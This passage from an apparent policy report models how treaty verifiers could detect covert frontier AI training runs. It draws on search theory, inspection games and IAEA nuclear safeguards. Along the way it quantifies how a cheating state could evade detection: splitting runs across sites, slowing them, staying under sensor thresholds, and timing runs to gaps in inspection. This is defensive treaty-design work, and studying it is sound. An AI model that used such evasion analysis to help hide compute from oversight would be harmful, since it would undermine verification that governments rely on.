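Splitting also raises the number of chips. In Epoch AI's trend, going from one node to eight carries a 1.5-fold penalty, so N grows as K^0.195. Substituting this into the formula above makes the size hazard scale as K^(1 − 0.805β). Splitting therefore reduces the size hazard only if β is above about 1.24, whereas stretching reduces the size term for any β above 1.

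The next table assumes a 12-month run and sets b to 0.1% a month, the figure used in an earlier example for the chance of finding any one site.

| Sites | Total chips | Detection before completion, β = 2 | Detection before completion, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 27% | 55% |
| 2 | 9,200 | 23% | 59% |
| 4 | 10,500 | 22% | 64% |
| 8 | 12,000 | 23% | 70% |
| 34 | 15,900 | 42% | 84% |
| 100 | 19,600 | 74% | 95% |

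When β = 2, splitting the run across a few sites slightly lowers the chance of detection, but using many sites makes the run much easier to find. The best number of sites depends heavily on b, the monthly risk of detection that each site adds. If b were only 0.01%, the best number would be about 17, and the chance of detection would be 16%. If b were 1%, the best number would be one.

A party can also choose both the length of the run and the number of sites. With β = 2 and b back at 0.1%, the least risky plan would be 16 sites for just under four months, with an 18% chance of detection. Splitting already makes each site inconspicuous, so the party gains nothing by also running slowly. But this plan needs about 42,000 chips, and the calculation so far leaves out any risk from buying and installing them.

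That omission is serious because construction and purchases can be the most visible part of a secret project. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers an extreme case, a data center on the seabed, and finds that it is easiest to detect during construction, when a verifier can watch the few manufacturers of suitable pressure vessels and track the ships that lay power cables. A running site is much harder to find, though maintenance might still reveal it.

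A one-off term proportional to N can represent this early exposure. If buying 29,200 chips carries a 20% risk alone, the 16-site plan's total risk rises from 18% to 41%. The best plan is then three sites for about a year, with about 9,600 chips and a 28% chance of detection. For a single site with no separate site term, early exposure lengthens the least risky run from 15 months to 17. With this term, stretching can also help slightly when β = 1, because a slower run requires buying fewer chips. The least risky run in that case lasts 8.6 months, but its risk is 56%, only four points lower than for the 100-day run.

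### Random searches and nuclear programs

The exponential formula is standard in search theory, which operations researchers developed for the US Navy's submarine hunts in the Second World War. If a searcher moves at random through an area A for a distance L, and would notice the target anywhere within a strip of width W, the chance of success is

1 − e^(−W × L / A)

A longer training run gives the searcher time to cover more distance, and a smaller site narrows the strip. The strip's width, W, therefore has the same role as the size term in the hazard model.

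A verifier that picks sites at random wastes some checks on sites it has already visited. The earlier inspectorate, with 20 checks a week and 1,325 sites on its list, has a 54% chance of reaching the right site within a year if it picks at random each time, and a 78% chance if it works through the list without repeats. Without repeats, the hazard rises as the list of unchecked sites gets shorter, so long runs are riskier than they are in the model. A party could respond by moving its chips into a building that inspectors had already checked, so the inspectorate would still need to make some repeat visits.

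The closest published model to this one, from Allison and Herzog's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), calculates the chance that at least one state secretly builds a nuclear bomb within ten years. They estimate the expected number of undetected attempts, R, and convert it into a probability with 1 − e^(−R), so an expected 0.4 attempts gives a 33% chance. They assume one attempt every 20 years on average, and in their model detection becomes less likely as technologies that help states build bombs in secret improve. The formula requires decisions to build weapons to be independent of one another, and they acknowledge that real decisions aren't.

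Allison and Herzog also assume that some risk of discovery remains however good the concealment, which is the idea behind h0, but they set it at 10% per attempt, regardless of how long the attempt takes. If background risk works that way for AI training, stretching a run does not add to it. With β = 2, the chance of detection would fall from 25% for a 12-month run to 18% for a 24-month one, and would keep falling for longer runs until the run became obsolete. The monthly version seems more accurate for informants and spies, since staff can talk at any time. But if the people most likely to talk do so early, the actual risk is somewhere between the two versions.

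The 10% is an assumption. Allison and Herzog report that raising it to 15% would halve the expected number of undetected attempts in their fastest scenarios. By their formula, the number should fall by only about 6%, because the share of attempts that can escape falls from 90% to 85%.

### Parties that plan around inspections

With a constant hazard, the party can't improve its chances by choosing when to start. Inspection games, a branch of game theory, cover the case where it can. According to *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), the field began with arms control studies in the 1960s, and one of its main subjects is how inspectors should use limited resources against an opponent who plans ahead.

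*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes an early example by Dresher. An inspector has a fixed number of visits to distribute over a larger number of periods. The other side can count the visits and breaks the rules in at most one period, so a violation is safe once the inspector has used the last visit. A training run takes up many periods, and stretching it makes it harder to exploit a predictable gap in inspections. If inspectors could visit a site twice a year and had used both visits by the end of June, a 100-day run could start in July and finish uninspected by mid-October. A two-year run would still be going when the inspectors received their next allowance of visits.

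In other games, the payoffs depend on how long a violation goes unnoticed. Krieger (2008), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game*, considers a plant whose operator might divert valuable material between inspections. The operator tries to maximize the time between the diversion and its discovery, while the inspector tries to minimize it. *Imperfect inspection games over time* treats the inspector's loss as proportional to this delay.

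In a simple model, inspectors always visit a site at the end of the year and once more during it, and each visit exposes any violation under way. If the extra visit always comes in the middle of the year, an operator who starts right after an inspection can go undetected for six months. The inspectors can do better by choosing the date at random. If they choose a date t, measured as a fraction of the year, between 0 and 1 − 1/e (mid-August) with probability density 1 / (1 − t), the average delay before detection is at most 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months, for any start date the operator fixes in advance.

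This advantage disappears if the operator can wait and see. If the extra visit comes a fraction t of the way through the year, starting on January 1 gains the operator t of a year before the visit, and starting immediately after it gains 1 − t. These add up to a full year, so one of the two plans gives the operator an average of at least six months. Seeing the inspectors arrive therefore gains the operator about seven weeks. Avenhaus, writing about practical uses of inspection games, notes that the best inspection schedule is sensitive to such assumptions.

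Inspectors can prevent the party from timing its run by making a visit equally likely on every day, whatever has happened before. With two visits a year on average, the expected delay until the next visit is six months from any starting date, and the party learns nothing useful from past visits. The constant hazard in the model represents this schedule. But a site would have a 14% chance of receiving no visit in a given year.

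Inspectors also make mistakes, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes games that allow for missed violations and false alarms. Missed violations are easy to include in the hazard model. If inspectors recognize only half of the prohibited sites they visit, the part of the hazard that comes from inspections falls by half. False alarms reduce detection indirectly, by taking up visits that could have gone to other sites.

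For a verifier who wants to stop a run, the chance of detecting it before a deadline may matter more than the average delay. *Analysis Of A Discrete Time Critical Time Se-No Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2020) uses such a deadline, called a critical time, after which detection comes too late. For AI training, the natural deadline is the completion of the model. A schedule that minimizes the average delay may not maximize the chance of detection before completion.

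### Where the model breaks down

The smooth curve N^β poorly describes a sensor with a minimum detectable size. If satellites never detect sites below 10 MW, a party with about 7,700 H100s would face only the background hazard and finish in 12.5 months with a 12% chance of detection. The smooth curve with β = 2 gives 26% for the same run. A verifier who fitted a curve to results from large sites could therefore badly overestimate the chance of detecting sites just below the limit.

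For runs split across several sites, the model also assumes that finding any one site counts as detecting the run. If only a quarter of discoveries led to proof of a larger operation, the detection risk for the 34-site run in the table would fall from 42% to 20%, below the 27% for a single site.

The model also treats discoveries at different sites as independent, although finding one site may lead inspectors to the others. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) cites work by Kilgour and Avenhaus on dividing limited inspections among several parties, but those parties are also independent. Scheduling inspections across both places and dates is hard even without such links, and Avenhaus and Krieger (2013) call it "a difficult problem" in the subtitle of *Distributing inspections in space and time*.

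A verifier may also get better at detection during the run. With β = 2, a new sensor that quadrupled the size hazard after the first year would raise the 24-month run's chance of detection from 28% to 37%, but it would come too late to affect the 12-month run. Allison and Herzog expect detection to improve in sudden steps, often after a crisis, as when the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991 led to broader powers for inspectors. They find that when concealment is improving quickly, deploying a better detection method two years earlier reduces risk more than making it twice as good.

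The hardest problem is that nobody knows h0, a or β. The record of discovered violations doesn't supply these values because it omits undetected violations. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follow-up on research priorities says further effort could significantly improve estimates for covert projects, but better estimates would still leave a range of values.

Uncertainty about the hazard lengthens the lag a verifier should expect. If the hazard is definitely 2.5% a month, the median time to detection is 28 months. If it is equally likely to be 0.5% or 4.5%, the average hazard is the same but the median rises to 39 months, because the long waits in the low-hazard case outweigh the quick detections in the high-hazard case. If a run exists and two years pass without any evidence of it, there is a 72% chance that the hazard is 0.5%, and the verifier should expect to wait even longer.

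## Choosing the detection lag to plan for

A verifier can work out how early it must detect a secret run, even though it can't know in advance how long detection will take. The deadline depends on how soon the model becomes dangerous and how long governments need to act once they have evidence. It is very different for fast and slow runs, so the verifier needs a figure for each.

### The planning rule

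Evidence helps only if governments still have time to act on it. The verifier therefore has to meet this condition:

detection lag + time to confirm + time to respond < time until the model is dangerous

The time to confirm starts with the first evidence and ends with a finding that other governments accept. It may include an argument over access to the site. The time to respond starts with that finding and ends when training stops. The party can keep training throughout both periods.

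The right-hand side is the hardest part to estimate. The deadline has to come some time after the run becomes illegal, because the 10^26 FLOP run passes MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP after one day if it lasts 100 days, or after a week if it lasts 24 months, and no government could react that fast. The latest sensible deadline is the end of the run, but the danger may come earlier because a party can also use a checkpoint of an unfinished model.

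The deadline may also depend on a rival's progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyzes a pause in AI development between two countries, one of them six months ahead. If the country that is behind cheats, the other has to respond before the secret program catches up. A program that starts when the pause does takes 12 months to catch up. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, one that starts a year later takes only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years takes 5.7. A ten-month detection lag would be short enough at the start but too long a year later. These figures come from an illustrative scenario in which computing capacity doubles every six months, but any treaty that lets chip stocks grow would have to shorten its planned lag over time.

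### A fast run and a slow run

The table applies the planning rule to the 100-day and 24-month versions of the 10^26 FLOP run, assuming that confirmation and response take 30 days each. Its last row uses the invented hazards from earlier, 21% and 1.4% a month, which are based on the assumption that a site's visibility falls with the square of its size.

| | 100-day run | 24-month run |
|---|---|---|
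| H100 chips in use | 29,200 | 4,000 |
| Longest acceptable lag if only the finished model is dangerous | 40 days | 670 days |
| Longest acceptable lag if the half-trained model is dangerous | None | 305 days |
| Monthly chance of detection that gives 90% success before the finished-model deadline | 83% | 10% |
| Chance of success before that deadline at the invented hazards | 24% | 26% |

The verifier is about equally likely to succeed in both cases. The fast run is easy to notice, but the verifier has hardly any time to do so. With the slow run it has almost two years, but there are few signs to find. If visibility fell only in proportion to size, the chance of catching the slow run in time would be 56%.

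If a half-trained model is dangerous, the fast run produces one after 50 days, so a 60-day response would come too late even if it began on the first day of training. The verifier would need evidence from before training began, such as chip purchases or construction.

A verifier would do better to aim for a certain probability of detection by a deadline, with separate targets for fast and slow runs, than to plan around an average lag. The average of the two acceptable lags is 355 days, by which time the fast run would have been over for eight months. Averages of past cases can also mislead because they leave out runs that were never found. If a verifier found half of all secret runs after two months and never found the rest because they stayed below its sensors' limits, the average lag in its records would be two months.

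The right target depends on how many chips the party has hidden. With 200,000 hidden H100s, the low end of the AI Futures Project's range for China, the run would take about two weeks, and a verifier with a 60-day response couldn't meet the planning rule at all. Chips in storage count as well. If a party a year into the slow run had another 25,200 chips and switched them on when inspectors started asking questions, it could finish in 50 days. The 670-day figure is therefore safe only if the verifier is confident that the party has few chips in reserve.

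### Deadlines in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long experience with such deadlines. Its inspectors check that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency's 2001 glossary ties the permitted detection time to conversion time, the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. Estimates of conversion time assume that the state has already built the necessary facilities and tested its methods.

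| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unused compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals apply to states where the agency hasn't ruled out undeclared nuclear activity, and the agency may allow longer goals elsewhere. The goals only roughly match the conversion times. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could have the bomb parts ready weeks before the one-month goal expired. The goals leave almost no time for confirmation and response, so they are too long by the planning rule. Governments have a little more time than the conversion time, because it excludes transport and the assembly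 of the bomb.

The IAEA distinguishes two ways of diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material, the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb (8 kg for plutonium). In an abrupt diversion, the state takes all of it at once or within a short time. In a protracted diversion, it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period, the interval between two full inventories. The IAEA's timeliness goals, which set deadlines for detection, apply to abrupt diversion. For protracted diversion, inspectors have to establish that no significant quantity went missing over the whole period. A verifier of AI training likewise needs both a deadline for detecting fast violations and a check on the total that slow ones add up to over a longer period.

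More recently, the IAEA has also set targets for individual states. Its 2022 glossary gives the example of a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given time.

### Why small losses are harder to find

For each period, nuclear inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

With perfect measurements, the answer would be zero unless material had gone missing. Real measurements have errors, so inspectors raise an alarm only when the answer exceeds a threshold. They usually set the threshold so that a plant with no missing material has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

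A state that takes nuclear material in small portions keeps each loss below the measurement error. Inspectors can add up the results from many periods to make the total loss visible, but the errors add up too. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) calculates this effect for a model plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. The typical error was 4 kg over a period of five working days. If errors in different periods were independent, they would partly cancel, and the error over 60 periods would be about 31 kg. The calculated error was 154 kg, because an instrument that reads slightly high does so every time.

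They then tried several tests on a loss of 50 kg, about six significant quantities. Here are two of them, each with a false alarm rate of about 5% over the 60 periods:

| Test | Chance of detection, loss in two blocks of six periods | Chance of detection, loss spread evenly over 60 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Running total of missing material | 6–9% | 9% |
| Departures from the pattern of earlier periods | Over 99% | 5% |

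The second test almost always finds the concentrated losses, but it detects a steady loss no more often than it raises false alarms, because a steady loss looks just like the constant error of a badly adjusted instrument. When losses began in the first period and continued for 40 periods, tests of this kind failed to detect them until they stopped. Avenhaus (1987), in *On the Effect of Systematic Errors in Near Real Time Accountancy*, found that the average time to detection can tend toward infinity if inspectors don't know how large the constant errors are.

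Avenhaus and Jaech showed in 1981 that adding up the measured losses over all the inventory periods, and ignoring the results in between, gives inspectors the best guaranteed chance of detection against an opponent who chooses the least detectable pattern. But this gives no warning until the last period ends. Sequential tests, in which inspectors decide after every inventory whether to raise an alarm, can give a much earlier warning. When concentrated losses began in period 20, such tests raised the alarm two to four periods later on average.

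Avenhaus (1982), in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods*, recommends sequential tests mainly for abrupt diversion and a single test at the end for protracted diversion. According to *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, inspectors can't have the most sensitive and the most timely detection at once. Avenhaus and colleagues conclude that one test of each kind would cover most diversion patterns if inspectors divide the permitted false alarms between the two tests. Even so, a steady loss at the model plant had to reach about 500 kg before the best test had a 95% chance of detecting it.

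### Where chips differ from plutonium

Verifiers could keep similar accounts for chips, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data center records what its chips do, the verifier checks the records, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Constant errors would be a problem here too. If the accounts of a data center with 10,000 H100s always left 1% of the work unexplained, the gap would be 100 chip-months every month. A party could use those chip-months to reach 10^24 FLOP in under ten months, but it would need 80 years to reach 10^26. Accounts that accurate would be good enough for a high limit but not for MIRI's.

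The comparison fails in other ways. Diverted plutonium is missing from the stock, but a prohibited run removes no chips, so counting them doesn't show how they were used. Plutonium also needs further processing before it can be used in a weapon, which gives inspectors more time. A finished model needs none, and a party can copy it before anyone reaches the site.

Nuclear deadlines are also based on stable physical facts. The IAEA's 2001 and 2022 glossaries give the same significant quantities and conversion times. For AI, nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and even at Rahman's treaty rate, that amount would fall by more than half in two years. A treaty organization would therefore have to revise its equivalent of the conversion table every year or so.

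Finally, the timeliness goals help only with material that inspectors know about. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that an earlier IAEA system that focused on declared sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, though none of the weapons programs it missed produced a bomb. The strongest later systems have no known major failures, but have faced only a few known attempts at serious violations. Uranium and plutonium are also rare and radioactive, which makes them easier to track than chips.

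### How a verifier can change the lag

Governments can make the planning rule easier to meet by detecting runs sooner, acting faster or forcing a cheating party to train more slowly. Their main options affect the two planning cases differently:

| Measure | 100-day run | 24-month run | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower registration threshold | Quicker confirmation | Quicker confirmation | Many more sites to register and inspect |
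| Fewer unregistered chips | Slower or impossible | Slower or impossible | Tracking of every chip |
| Adding up compute over years | Little effect | Total can't restart each year | Long storage of sensitive records |
| More frequent checks | Shorter lag | Shorter lag if checks reach the site | False alarms and access |
| Response in 20 days instead of 60 | Acceptable lag rises from 40 to 80 days | Acceptable lag rises from 670 to 710 days | Mistaken penalties |

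If a treaty requires registration of every cluster above 1,000 H100s, inspectors who find an unregistered one can prove a violation as soon as they have counted the chips, without having to show what the chips were training. MIRI's memory limit has the same advantage for smaller clusters.

The threshold also determines how long one unregistered cluster would need to break the ban on training. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in MIRI's proposal and two others, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues. At 40% utilization, they imply these times:

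| Proposal | Ban on training above | Cluster oversight starts at | Time for one cluster at that size to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | 5 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s | 79 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | About 100 H100s | 790 years |

MIRI's thresholds are the lowest, yet a party could break its ban with the fewest unregistered clusters. Assuming no losses from slow connections, the party would need three clusters to finish a prohibited run in two years, compared with about 40 under Aguirre's proposal. A ban as low as MIRI's therefore depends more on finding small clusters. This doesn't make the other treaties safer, since they would permit licensed runs up to 1,000 times as large.

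Lowering the registration threshold to compensate would be expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide above 0.1 MW, which is roughly the power that 100 H100s need. The earlier figure for data centers above 10 MW was up to 1,325. *The Closing Window* also warns that a lower threshold would make tracking more intrusive.

**Unregistered chips.** Reducing a party's hidden stock to 4,000 H100s would remove the fast case and leave only the two-year run. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments track all new chips into monitored sites, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement starts. Slower growth in chip stocks would also keep the planned lag valid for longer. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain their agreement for 18.9 months if computing capacity doubles every six months, but 10.9 months if it doubles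 every three.

**Adding up compute.** The verifier would have to store detailed records for several years to keep a 24-month run from appearing as two or three smaller ones. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on lessons from arms control, Daley (2026) warns that even summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also analyze old records later with better AI.

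Inspectors who visited every known site at least once every 40 days would catch the fast run in time, if they recognized it. For the slow run, one visit a year would be enough.

But frequent tests produce more false alarms. If one test has a 5% false alarm rate, an honest site tested every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Monthly tests at 1,325 sites would raise about 66 false alarms a month, and checking them would take three-quarters of the time of the earlier inspectorate that could check 20 sites a week. Inspectors could bring each site's risk of a false alarm back to 5% a year by raising the alarm threshold by about 60%, but each test would then miss more violations.

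Continuous monitoring built into chips could reduce the lag to days, but only for registered chips. Experts cited in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* disagree about whether such monitoring could work between rival states. The most optimistic expect production at scale within two years, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

**Agreed responses.** Governments could agree in advance on what counts as a violation and how they would respond. In the worked example, cutting the time for confirmation and response from 60 days to 20 raises the chance of stopping the fast run from 24% to 42%, but the chance of stopping the slow one only from 26% to 27%. Doubling the monthly hazard of detection instead would raise the chances to 42% for the fast run and 45% for the slow one. A quicker response therefore helps mainly against fast runs, while better detection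 helps against both.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a system, modeled on the chemical weapons treaty, that lets members request surprise inspections when they suspect a violation. These inspections could shorten the time needed to confirm one. Daley recommends a rapid challenge process followed by graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspended access to markets. Starting with the milder steps would limit the harm from a false alarm. Avenhaus argued in 1982 that every statistical alarm needs a second stage of investigation, and noted that nuclear inspectors had no precise procedure for one. AI inspectors would need to agree on that procedure beforehand, because an argument about it could use up the 40 days available in the fast case.

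### How much undetected cheating to accept

Targets such as 90% detection within 40 days aren't purely technical, because somebody has to decide how much cheating may go undetected. Daley illustrates this with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Earthquake sensors couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Each number reflected how much uncertainty, and how much risk of spying, the government was willing to accept, and neither followed from the science. The two governments failed to agree on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

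Calculation can show how much such a dispute matters, though it can't settle it. Suppose AI inspectors had a list of 100 suspect sites and visited a different one each time. Three visits a year would give them about a 6% chance of reaching the right site before the slow run's 670-day deadline, and seven would give them about 13%. For the fast run, the chance would be less than 1% at either rate. Negotiators would gain more by finding ways to shorten the list than by arguing over three or seven visits a year.

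The acceptable risk also depends on whether the aim is to deter cheating or to stop it. With the invented payoffs in Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection within the 12-month window is enough to make cheating unattractive. The average wait for a finding is then 31 months, and a party that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing the chance of success to 10% would take six times the detection rate, with an average wait of about five months. A government that thinks one secret model could be catastrophic has reason to insist on the shorter wait, while one that trusts its rival to weigh the likely gains and losses might accept the longer one.

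Opponents of a treaty can exploit this uncertainty. In the test-ban debate, they pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose the most alarming ones. Daley expects similar arguments about every way of hiding a training run. Demands for more certainty would lead to more intrusive inspections, which would make states more afraid of spying and less willing to grant access.

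To limit this, Daley suggests that rival states test detection methods together before they negotiate, and design monitoring to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a state is complying. Scientists did such joint work for the later comprehensive test ban, but it took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

Governments could also follow the example of the 1963 nuclear test ban and leave out what they can't verify. They might ban only runs large enough to detect in time and accept that smaller ones will sometimes go unnoticed. That compromise would be less stable for AI than it was for nuclear tests, because each improvement in training methods would make the runs below the limit more dangerous.
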